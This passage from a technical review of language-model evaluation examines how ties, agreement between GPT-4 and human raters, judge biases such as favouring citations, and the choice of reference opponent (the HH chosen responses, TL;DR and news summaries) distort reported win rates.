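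Davidson's model also gives the half-tie score a theoretical basis. Once ν is fixed, each competitor's record affects the estimated strengths only through its wins plus half its ties. If every model has faced the same opponents equally often, ranking them by strength gives the same order as ranking them by half-tie score. The estimated gaps differ, though. Yuan and colleagues' model is estimated to be 2.8 times as strong as the chosen responses (74 to 26) when ties are entered as half-wins in the Bradley–Terry model, and 5.4 times as strong in Davidson's.

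Zhong and colleagues use a version of Davidson's model to rank 15 language models, and enter the reference answers as an anonymous sixteenth competitor. The reference answers came fourth, with a rating of 1590.5, and won 57.8% of their comparisons. GLM-5.1 came sixth, with a rating of 1581.9, even though it won a higher share of its comparisons (59.1%). Ties may partly explain this, but the ratings also reflect how strongly the judge preferred one side, and they are averages over six subject areas.

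Ties can also produce results that seem contradictory. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. This need not be an error. If the judge only notices differences above a threshold, A can be slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, with only the combined difference large enough to notice. Huang and colleagues treat the pattern as an inconsistency, like a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They reword each prompt several times and discard the versions that produce too many such patterns, which could remove sound judgments along with bad ones.

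### Do ties mean that two models are equally good?

In both Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's, ties are most common between equally strong competitors. Rating systems borrowed from chess similarly treat a draw as a sign that two players are close in strength. Under the Elo system, a player rated 100 points above another should score about 0.64 points per game, with half a point for a draw. If the two draw, the higher-rated player scores 0.14 less than expected and loses rating points to the lower-rated one, which brings their ratings closer together.

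Tang and colleagues tested whether this is right for language models. They used three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The datasets contain 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 votes on models that search the web, and 30,000 votes on models that handle images. In each dataset, between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws.

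They went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result (win, loss or draw) from the current ratings before updating them. They tested each of four rating systems twice, once with the usual updates and once with no update after a draw. Skipping the updates after draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. If draws showed that two models were equal, skipping those updates should have made the predictions worse.

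The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo and between 0.5% and 1.1% for the others. The absolute gains were small. With Elo on the web-search data, for instance, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so fewer updates alone do not explain the gains.

To find out what makes a draw likely, the team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Nearly any model can answer a very easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question will often be the same. The most subjective questions produced fewer draws, and other ratings made no significant difference. Because GPT-4.1 assigned the ratings, they may not match what people find easy or objective.

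The gap between two models' ratings was much less related to draws. Across all 106,000 votes on text models, draws were about equally likely at almost every size of gap. They were slightly rarer, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps.

Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the question and not equal ability. But even under Davidson's model, ratings would be only weakly linked to draws unless many of the pairs were badly mismatched. If ν is set so that equal competitors tie 35% of the time, the model predicts 34% ties when one competitor is twice as strong as the other, 32% when it is three times as strong, and 24% when it is nine times as strong. The finding about easy questions is a stronger objection to these models, since they apply one tie parameter to every question.

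The choice of prompts affects the tie rate in a comparison with the chosen responses of a preference dataset. Suppose a model has 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses on 100 prompts, and the researchers add 100 prompts so easy that every comparison on them is a tie. The raw win rate falls from 50% to 25% and the half-tie score from 60% to 55%, while the win-or-tie rate rises from 70% to 85%. Only the decisive win rate stays the same, at 62.5%, because it excludes ties. But a decisive win rate of 62.5% could also rest on eight decided pairs out of a thousand, which would leave a very wide margin of error.

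### When the instructions create ties

Zhao and colleagues studied how a judge's instructions affect ties. Many AI systems add source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence to their answers, and judges may reward these additions even when they contribute nothing, which is a known type of bias. The researchers took answers to 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one source. They added citations to one copy of each answer without changing its content, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

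When asked only to choose the better answer, with ties allowed, GPT-5.5 chose the copy with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The judges hardly ever chose the plain copy, so the net win rates for citations were almost as high. Answers padded with filler instead of citations lost at least 92% of the time, so length did not cause the preference. Under a strict instruction to ignore citations and presentation, all three judges declared a tie every time.

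The researchers then tested the same kind of instruction on pairs with a real difference. In 100 of these, both answers were correct, but the plain one gave all the necessary evidence while the one with citations left out or weakened a step. One question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers were "Coahuila, Mexico", but only the plain one included the fact connecting the group that lives there to the Black Seminoles. Two people judged all 100 pairs without knowing which answer was supposed to be better. They agreed on every pair and preferred the plain answer on 91.

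The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer under three of the study's five prompts. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Judge | Choose the better answer | Correctness first, then completeness | Tie if both final answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
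| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 43% | 52% |

The collapse under the last prompt reflects its instructions rather than poor judgment. It told the judges to declare a tie when both final answers were correct, even if one gave better support, and most of them largely did so. The middle prompt is the fairer test because it told them to ignore citations, length and polish, but explicitly allowed them to use completeness and specific reasoning to break a tie. GPT-5.5 did this almost perfectly, while Claude declared ties in 28.5% of its verdicts and Gemma in 57%. Results also depended on how the worse answer fell short. On 50 pairs about financial calculations, where the worse answer skipped a step in the arithmetic, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time under the middle prompt and DeepSeek only 46%.

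From these results, Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie. An equivalence tie is the correct verdict on two answers with the same content. A calibrated tie is a reasonable verdict on a pair so close that people don't prefer either answer. On 100 such pairs, at least one of the two people called a tie on 96, and under the middle prompt GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek declared ties about 99% of the time. A resolution-destroying tie hides a difference that people can see. When Claude declared a tie on a pair with a real gap under the middle prompt, people had also called it a tie only 12% of the time, compared with 15% for DeepSeek.

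The tie rate alone does not distinguish between these kinds, and some ways of counting hide the problem. Suppose the model under test had written all the better answers in the pairs with a real gap. When Claude's prompt changed from the simplest to the middle one, the model's raw win rate would have fallen from 100% to 71.5% and its half-tie score to about 86%. Its decisive win rate would have stayed at 100%, hiding the fact that the judge had become less discerning. The decisive win rate also exaggerates the original bias. When GPT-5.5 judged the identical answers, the copies with citations had a decisive win rate of 100%, although about one verdict in seven was a tie.

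Researchers can check for this by including a few pairs with identical content, which a good judge should call ties, and a few with a modest difference that people reliably notice, for which the judge should pick a winner. Zhao and colleagues' pairs came largely from templates, and only two people judged most of them, so the reported percentages may not carry over to ordinary conversations or summaries.

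They also split the judge's work into two calls. In the first, the judge removed the citations and listed each answer's facts, reasoning and missing support. In the second, it compared the lists without seeing the original answers. On the pairs with a real gap, each of the five judges then chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, and answers no longer won because of their citations. The method cost more than five times as much as a single call. Much of the judging may have happened in the first call, since the judge had already listed what each answer was missing.

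## Do GPT-4 and human raters give the same win rates?

Two judges can give the same verdict on individual comparisons, which the agreement rate measures, or produce the same win rate over a whole set of comparisons. Either can happen without the other. Suppose a person and GPT-4 judge the same 100 pairs, with no ties allowed. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Disagreements cancel out | Disagreements all favour the model |
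|---|---|---|
| Both pick the model | 30 | 50 |
| Both pick the opponent | 30 | 35 |
| Only the person picks the model | 20 | 0 |
| Only GPT-4 picks the model | 20 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 60% | 85% |
| Win rate according to the person | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4 | 50% | 65% |

In the first outcome, the two judges disagree on 40 pairs, but 20 of the disagreements go each way, so the win rates are equal. In the second, they disagree on only 15 pairs, but GPT-4 counts all 15 as wins and the person counts none of them, so GPT-4's judgments give a win rate 15 points higher than the person's. When there are no ties, the gap between the win rates is the difference between the share of pairs that only GPT-4 counts as wins and the share that only the person does, so it can't exceed the disagreement rate. An agreement rate of 85% therefore guarantees only that the win rates are within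 15 points of each other.

### The human study behind the DPO results

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of volunteers on TL;DR summaries. They paired summaries from PPO at temperature 0 with summaries from DPO at temperature 0.25, the starting model at 0.25, and PPO at temperature 1. They chose these three to cover good, middling and poor summaries. They drew 150 pairs for DPO, 125 for the starting model and 100 for PPO at temperature 1. Two volunteers judged each pair, except those with the starting model, which had one judge each. The researchers left out one volunteer who finished too late, which left 600 judgments, or 593 without the ties.

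| | DPO | Starting model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Agreement, people and GPT-4 (concise) | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, people and GPT-4 (simple) | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

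People and GPT-4 ranked the three challengers in the same order with either prompt, but GPT-4 gave every challenger a lower win rate than people did. The gaps were 4, 11 and 5 points with the concise prompt and 11, 16 and 4 points with the simple one. With the simple prompt, the 11-point gap for DPO changes which method comes out ahead.

The DPO column also shows that higher agreement on individual judgments doesn't guarantee a closer win rate. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt than with the concise one (70% against 67%), but its win rate was much further from theirs. With the concise prompt, the disagreements nearly cancelled out. The person picked DPO and GPT-4 picked PPO on roughly 18% of judgments, and the reverse happened on roughly 15%. With the simple prompt, the figures were about 20% and 10%. The three-point difference in agreement comes to only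 about eight judgments and could easily be luck. Still, choosing the prompt by its agreement rate on these pairs would have meant choosing the one with the win rate further from the human one.

The high agreement on PPO at temperature 1 is less impressive than it looks. People picked its summary only 17% of the time, so a judge that always picked the opponent, without reading anything, would have agreed with them 83% of the time. It would also have reported a win rate of zero. GPT-4 managed 85%. A common correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

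κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its own win rate but gave its verdicts at random. Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. From the published rates, κ between people and GPT-4 with the concise prompt is about 0.33 for DPO, 0.56 for the starting model and 0.40 for PPO at temperature 1. Between two people, it is about 0.28 for DPO and 0.54 for PPO. So GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as another person did on the close DPO comparison, and somewhat less well on the lopsided PPO comparison. The starting model has the highest kappa between people and GPT-4, but also the largest gap between their win rates with that prompt, 11 points, because GPT-4 ruled against it in most of the disagreements.

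GPT-4's published reasons suggest how it can disagree with an attentive reader. One post, from a weight-loss forum called "loseit", asked whether a pasta with little more than half the usual calories was too good to be true. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary because, unlike PPO's, it did not assume "the need for weight loss". A rater who noticed the forum's name might well have thought the assumption was right.

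Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was "a reasonable proxy for human evaluations", but they tested this only on summaries, comparing one model's with another's. Their main results instead compare a model's answers with the posters' own summaries and the HH chosen responses. They did not check either of those win rates with human raters, and a judge that is fair between two similar models may not be fair between a model and a Reddit user.

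### GPT-4 and people on the HH chosen responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, had both GPT-4 and human annotators compare a model's answers with the chosen responses. Their method, PRO, trains a model on a ranking of several responses at once instead of one pair at a time. For this test they used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained on the ordinary HH pairs. GPT-4 made each comparison in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. Three annotators judged the same examples, with the order shuffled.

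The samples come from four parts of HH. "Base" is the data that Bai and colleagues collected first. In "rejection", workers saw replies that a preference model had picked as the best of many candidates. In "online", the replies came from models that the team kept retraining on new feedback. Each cell gives the PRO model's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Part of HH | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
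| Harmless, base | 60 / 5 / 35 | 20 / 55 / 25 |
| Helpful, base | 77.5 / 0 / 22.5 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| Helpful, online | 27.5 / 12.5 / 60 | 20 / 50 / 30 |
| Helpful, rejection | 55 / 0 / 45 | 30 / 60 / 10 |
| Average | 55.00 / 4.37 / 40.63 | 22.50 / 56.25 / 21.25 |

On the harmless part, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers by 60 to 35, while human raters preferred the chosen responses by 25 to 20. On the base part of the helpful data, GPT-4 gave the model its largest win, while human raters called most pairs ties and split evenly on the rest. Both preferred the chosen responses on the online part, where the replies came from models that had already learned from feedback and were probably harder to beat. Both preferred the model's answers on the rejection part, human raters by three to one and GPT-4 narrowly.

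The human percentages are all multiples of 5 and GPT-4's are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 20 pairs in each part, with GPT-4 judging each pair twice. If so, people preferred the model on 18 of the 80 pairs and the chosen response on 17. The paper describes both humans and GPT-4 as "significantly favoring PRO", but a lead of one pair does not support that claim for the humans. The reversal on the harmless part also depends on a difference of one pair in the human ratings.

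The gap between GPT-4 and the human raters depends on how ties are counted. The model's raw win rate is 55% with GPT-4 as the judge and 22.5% with human raters. The half-tie scores, which count each tie as half a win, are about 57% and 51%. The decisive win rates, which leave ties out, are about 58% and 51%. Most of the raw gap therefore comes from ties, but a gap of six or seven points remains.

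The totals cannot show whether GPT-4 ever directly contradicted the annotators. In every row, GPT-4 has at least as many wins and at least as many losses as people do, so it could have agreed with them on every pair for which they picked a winner and differed only by picking winners on pairs they called ties. On the harmless part, this would mean that GPT-4 gave 40 of the 55 tied percentage points to the model and 10 to the chosen response, and left 5 as ties, which would be enough to produce the reversal. Even in this best case, GPT-4 and the annotators would have agreed on at most about 48% of the pairs, because people called far more ties than GPT-4 did.

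The instructions probably explain some of the difference in ties. According to Song and colleagues, annotators were asked to choose the better response or declare a tie, but GPT-4 was asked to select the better of two. Averaging the two orders also hides ties, because a pair counts as half a win and half a loss if GPT-4's choice changes when the responses are swapped. The table does not include the number of such pairs.

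### Agreement with and without ties

Researchers calculate agreement in at least three ways when judges can declare ties. They can count agreement only when both judges give the same verdict (win, tie or lose), drop every pair that either judge called a tie, or give partial credit when only one judge called a tie. Suppose two judges rate 100 pairs. They pick the same winner on 50, pick opposite winners on 10, and both call a tie on another 10. On the remaining 30, only one judge calls a tie.

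| Way of counting | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict out of three | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% |
| Drop all pairs with a tie | 50 / 60 | 83% |
| Half a point when only one judge calls a tie | (50 + 10 + 15) / 100 | 75% |

The best-known agreement figures for GPT-4 come from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Experts, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models that ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. On the first question of each conversation, the results were:

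| | GPT-4 and people | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Ties dropped | 85% | 81% | 50% |

Papers that use GPT-4 as a judge often cite the second row, usually as "over 80% agreement", but that row covers only about two thirds of the votes. The vote counts allow a rough estimate for the rest. In about 480 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, at least one of them called a tie, and both did in about a third of these. When two people were compared, the share was about a quarter. Neither GPT-4's votes nor a second person's reliably predicted which pairs someone would call a tie.

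Agreement between GPT-4 and people also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% of non-tied comparisons when the models had similar win rates to nearly all of them when one was much stronger. Rafailov and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, with 67% for DPO against PPO and 85% for the badly weakened PPO model. When a paper compares two similar training methods, agreement should therefore be closer to 70% than to 85%.

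*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, used the third way of counting and called it "tie-discounted accuracy". Two judges score one point if they give the same verdict, half a point if exactly one of them calls a tie, and nothing if they pick opposite winners. On 50 shared pairs, GPT-4's agreement was 78% with crowdworkers and 79% with the paper's authors. Crowdworkers' agreement was 82% with one another and 81% with the authors, and the authors' agreement among themselves was 78%. GPT-4 was at the lower end of the human range, although with 50 pairs a single changed verdict can move a score by two points.

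Half credit makes sense because a tie is closer to a slight preference for A than a preference for B is. But it inflates agreement when ties are common. In Song and colleagues' comparison, people called ties on 56% of the pairs, so a judge that always declared a tie would have scored 78% agreement with them, the same as GPT-4 scored with the crowdworkers in *LIMA*. The measure also doesn't show which way a judge leans on the pairs that people call ties. A judge that always picks the model on those pairs gets the same half points as one that always picks the opponent, although their win rates could be very far apart.

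### Newer judges and human ties

Later models still call fewer ties than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-question battles from Search Arena, a site where people compare two AI systems that search the web. People had voted for a tie between good answers in 20.5% of the battles and marked both answers as bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called a tie of either kind in 4.25%.

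People picked a winner in about 3,475 of the battles. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner in 2,298 of these (66%) and the opposite one in 1,102 (32%). It called the remaining 75 or so ties, which implies that it also called a tie in only about 9% of the roughly 1,630 battles that people had called ties. Those 1,630 battles make up 32% of the total but account for more than half of all the disagreements. The agreement rate is about 48% when win, tie and loss all count as verdicts, and 68% when every battle that either people or GPT-4.1 called a tie is excluded.

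This is partly because the prompt required GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. People could also vote for a tie when two quite different answers were equally good or equally useless, but GPT-4.1 had no instruction for those cases.

The researchers mainly tested another method, in which GPT-4.1 lists the facts that a good answer should contain and checks how many of them each answer includes. If the two scores are within 0.07 of each other, the result is a tie. Compared with direct judging, this method produced fewer opposite verdicts (817 instead of 1,102) but also fewer matching ones (1,862 instead of 2,298). In battles where both the person and the method picked a winner, they agreed 70% of the time, compared with 68% for direct judging. Opposite verdicts fell mostly because the method called more ties, since it was only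 slightly better at picking winners.

Instructions do not explain everything, however. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) told their judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain or the difference was minor. The two versions in each pair had the same answer and the same advertisement, but the ad was in a different place and its wording was adjusted slightly to fit. People and eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the versions on six questions, such as which one read more smoothly. In half of the comparisons, a label marked the ad as sponsored.

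Although the versions were so similar, none of the eight models rated more than 4.4% of pairs as ties on overall preference. When the question was which version kept the rest of the answer more useful, and the ad was labelled, GPT-5.4 rated 0.8% of pairs as ties and Llama-4-Maverick 72.3%. Calling nearly all of these pairs ties is defensible because the text of the answer was the same in both versions, but an ad in the middle arguably makes an answer harder to use. The models evidently apply different thresholds for a tie even when the prompt uses the same word.

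Across all six questions, the models chose the same one of three possible verdicts as people on 44% to 50% of the held-out comparisons. The published accuracy figures imply that people called ties on about 20% of these comparisons when the ad had a label and 17% when it did not. GPT-5.4 called a tie on fewer than 4% of the pairs that people had called ties. Llama-4-Maverick's tie rate for labelled ads, about 17% averaged over the six questions, was close to the human rate, but it called a tie on only 28% of the pairs that people had called ties. A judge can therefore call roughly the right number of ties, but call most of them on the wrong pairs.

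The eight judges were also more one-sided than people when their verdicts were added up. Ai and colleagues used a version of Davidson's model to estimate the strength of four ad positions, scaled to add up to 1. With labelled ads, people and Claude Opus 4.6 both liked the end of the answer best, but its estimated strength was 0.36 for people and 0.85 for Claude. Without labels, people preferred a position late in the answer, while seven of the eight models still preferred the end. These comparisons are a hard test of how a judge chooses between two similar texts, but they are much closer than most comparisons between a model's answer and a chosen response, so the percentages probably don't carry over.

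Ai and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the human verdicts. For ads without a label, training raised the share of human ties it identified from 22% to 53% and its overall accuracy from 37% to 56%, higher than that of any of the eight larger models. This suggests that people judge at least some ties consistently enough for a model to learn from them.

### Is agreeing as often as people do enough?

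Many papers, including those by Rafailov et al., Zheng et al. and Zhou et al., justify using a language model as a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This argument has some force, because a single human verdict is not ground truth and no judge can agree perfectly with raters who disagree among themselves. If researchers would have accepted another human rater, it seems unfair to reject a model that agrees with the existing raters equally well.

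Some disagreements may be human mistakes. Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning on pairs where they had disagreed with it. The people found the reasoning sensible in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own verdict in 34%. These figures could overstate human error, since a fluent explanation can also persuade people to abandon a correct verdict.

The argument works for single verdicts but not for win rates. Suppose that most people would prefer the model's answer on 50 pairs out of 100, and that each human rater disagrees with the majority on a random 20% of pairs. Two human raters then agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and each gives a win rate of about 50%. Now suppose that a language model used as a rater also disagrees with the majority on 20 pairs, but always in favour of the model's answer, perhaps because that answer is longer. This rater also agrees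 with each human rater 68% of the time, but it gives a win rate of 70%. With more pairs, the win rate would only settle closer to 70%. The individual biases of human raters partly cancel out across a group, whereas a single language model applies the same biases to every pair.

The human agreement rate used as a standard for GPT-4 depends on who the raters are. GPT-4's 67% agreement with humans on the DPO pairs looks good beside the 65% agreement between two volunteers, who were given only a short question and a survey form. Stiennon and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the same kind of task. The pairs were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a judge can look as good as a human because the humans had little guidance.

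Checking one language model against another is not a good substitute for checking it against human raters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on about 50,000 pairs from 17 public sources, including HH and the TL;DR comparisons. On average, two models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, but a model agreed with the dataset's label on only 66% of held-out pairs with a clear winner. Nine of the sources have human labels, two have AI labels and six come from benchmarks. Still, the models seem to share preferences that the labels do not reflect. Ai and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote among their eight judges predicted human verdicts at most marginally better than the best single judge did.

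Cao and colleagues also looked at why judges disagree. They had the models compare each pair on 87 separate qualities, such as specificity and humour. Even when two models preferred different responses overall, they agreed 86% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. On one question about working out at home, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better answer, but all 19 thought the second was more specific, and nearly all thought the first was more insightful. Seven people who judged 23 hand-picked cases also agreed more often on the separate qualities (92%) than on the better response (62%). Much of the disagreement between judges is therefore about which qualities matter most. But there are important exceptions, such as factual accuracy, where models that disagreed overall agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more accurate.

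If judges differ mainly in their priorities, a judge's bias depends on the responses it compares. A judge that gives more weight to detail than people do will overrate a model that writes detailed answers and underrate one that writes short ones. When two models have similar styles, the bias may affect them about equally and leave their order unchanged, as it did for the three challengers in the DPO study, but it will not be a constant that one can subtract. In Song and colleagues' table, GPT-4's half-tie score is 15 points higher than the human one on the harmless part and 27.5 points higher on the base part of the helpful data, but about 11 points lower on the online part and 5 points lower on the rejection part. With samples of 20 pairs, chance could explain much of these differences, but even as a rough picture they give no single correction that would turn GPT-4's rates into human ones.

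A better way to test a reported win rate is to have people judge a random sample of the pairs that GPT-4 judged, with the same instructions about ties. The researchers can then compare the two win rates and count how many disagreements went each way. For DPO on TL;DR, the volunteers would have had to compare DPO's summaries with the ones that Reddit users wrote.

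## How much does the result depend on the opponent?

Almost any competent model will beat a chosen response that was only the better of two poor answers. A model's win rate can therefore vary greatly between opponents even when its answers stay the same.

### The better of two answers

If one model wrote both answers in each pair and the rater correctly picked the better one, an equally good model will have a win rate of 33% against the chosen responses, not 50%. Its answer beats the chosen response only if it is the best of the three, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best.

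If the model instead writes *N* new answers and submits the best, there are *N* + 2 answers in all, and the best of these is new with probability *N*/(*N* + 2). The win rate is 50% with two new answers, 67% with four and 89% with 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) applies the same reasoning to an easier opponent, a single answer that nobody selected. The model then wins with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), so submitting the best of four answers wins 80% of the time without any further training.

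Some labels are wrong, which makes the chosen response easier to beat. If *a* is the share of labels that are right, the chosen response is really the worse answer in the remaining 1 − *a* of pairs, and a new answer beats the worse of two answers two thirds of the time. The win rate of a single new answer is then

*a* × 1/3 + (1 − *a*) × 2/3 = (2 − *a*)/3

With random labels (*a* = 1/2) this comes to 50%, because the chosen response is then just another answer from the model.

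The table shows this reasoning applied to the original model that wrote the dataset's answers and to a model that has learned to imitate the chosen responses perfectly.

| Opponent | Original model, all labels right | Original model, 75% right | Perfect imitator, all labels right | Perfect imitator, 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 33% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| New answer from the original model | 50% | 50% | 67% | 58% |
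| Rejected response | 67% | 58% | 83% | 67% |

The imitator is better than the original model but only as good as the chosen responses. So on a dataset like HH, a model can improve and still have a win rate of only 50%. The rate that indicates no improvement is the starting model's, which researchers have to measure against the same chosen responses. A model that goes from 20% to 40% has improved a lot, while one that had a 60% win rate before training and still has it afterward has not improved.

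A 50% win rate means something different on TL;DR, because the opponent is the poster's own summary rather than the better of two responses. A model that wrote exactly like the posters would win half the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate posters, and it came fairly close, at 43%.

### How many HH labels are right?

Bai and colleagues reported that researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which allows a first estimate. If the researchers were always right, *a* is 0.63 and the original model would win 46% of comparisons with the chosen responses. If researchers and crowdworkers made mistakes independently and equally often, each group was right about three quarters of the time, and the model would win 42%.

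A later check points to a similar figure. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three annotators relabel 160 HH pairs. The relabeling favored the rejected response in 25% of the pairs. In one of these pairs, a person says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The chosen response keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

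Some pairs have no right label. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both responses gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in an exam. When their own annotators disagreed, it was most often (37%) because they set different thresholds for the same criterion.

The formula also assumes that wrong labels are spread randomly across pairs. Raters probably make more mistakes when the two answers are almost equally good, and those mistakes matter less. If the mislabeled pairs were exactly the quarter closest in quality, the original model would win about 35% of the time instead of 42%.

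Annotators' mistakes can also consistently favour one kind of answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic, directional inconsistency among annotators in two preference datasets. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If annotators consistently favour confident answers, for example, the chosen responses will be more confident, and how hard they are to beat will depend on whether the judge also favours confidence.

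### How well do the other assumptions hold?

The derivation requires both answers to come from one model. Part of HH fits this requirement well. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a set of 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons with answers from a single 52-billion-parameter model. The later parts of HH, with their preselected answers and retrained models, fit less well and are harder to beat. Of the 64,832 TL;DR pairs, 26,831 (41%) consist of two summaries by the same model, according to the counts Stiennon and colleagues published.

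The derivation also uses a single scale of quality for both the rater and the judge. If their criteria were entirely different, the judge would favour the chosen response no more than any other answer, and the original model would win half the time. Random errors by the judge have a similar effect. If 20% of its verdicts were wrong, the original model's win rate would rise from 33% to 40%. Wrong labels, different criteria and random judging errors all push this rate towards 50%, so a model can seem to match the chosen responses partly because the measurement is noisy.

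For best-of-*N* selection, the formula gives an upper bound that real systems don't reach. It predicts that the best of 128 answers would beat the chosen response 98% of the time. In the DPO experiments on HH, the best of 128 fell well short of that rate, performing about as well as DPO, and drawing more answers brought no further gain. The answers came from a much smaller model than the ones behind HH, and the judge may have preferred a different answer from the one the reward model picked.

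### News summaries that lose to the first three sentences

References written by people also vary in quality. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate TL;DR summaries from 1 to 7. The labellers gave a perfect 7 to 23% of the Reddit posters' own summaries, 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the posters, and 45% of those from a model of the same size trained with human feedback. The typical TL;DR reference is therefore about as good an opponent as a 2020 imitation model.

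Labellers rated the CNN/Daily Mail references below a very simple baseline, the first three sentences of each article copied unchanged. The references averaged 5.54 and the baseline 6.23. The baseline was about 50% longer, which helped it cover more of the story, but it still scored slightly higher than the references, at 5.68, after an adjustment to equal length.

The researchers suspected a labelling error and checked 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. This is probably because the references are "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headlines out. The researchers concluded that the labellers' verdicts were mostly reasonable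 and that using the highlights as reference summaries could be a problem.

Even so, the DPO and PPO models trained on Reddit posts won only 36% and 26% against these references, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 should also have penalized the references for their defects, so the low rates probably reflect weak summaries by the models. Length is one likely cause. Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit-trained model wrote news summaries that averaged 175 characters, compared with 314 for the references, and labellers rated its summaries slightly lower than the references, at 5.25. Their analysis suggests that longer summaries would have scored higher. A win rate of 36% against these references thus shows that the model summarized news poorly, but a program that copies three sentences could probably get a high win rate, so a high rate would not show that a model summarizes news well.

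### Opponents get old

The answers in HH date from 2022 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. A strong 2026 model should beat the chosen response on nearly every prompt where a better answer is possible. Most of its remaining losses and ties would come from chosen responses that can't be improved, such as "You're welcome", and from the judge's mistakes and preferences. Two such models might win 95% and 96% of comparisons, and the difference would be very weak evidence of which is better.

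Even in newer tests, the opponent can be too weak to separate strong models clearly. The popular benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with an older version of GPT-4. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard for DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 94.9% means that DeepSeek-V3 is about 19 times as strong as its opponent. A model twice as strong as DeepSeek-V3 would win 97.4% of the time, only 2.5 points more. If DeepSeek-V3 had been level with its opponent, doubling its strength would have raised its win rate by about 17 points.

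An opponent can also be too strong, because weak models are as hard to tell apart at the bottom of the scale as strong models are at the top. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024, as the opponent for 37 models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 49.8%, but many models from 2023 scored between 5% and 25%.

Researchers can keep a dataset's prompts and replace the opponents. A model's answers to HH prompts, for example, don't have to be compared with the 2022 answers. The prompts are still in use, and *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (November 2026) takes 500 of them from the test split.

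### Rejected responses, starting models and human writers

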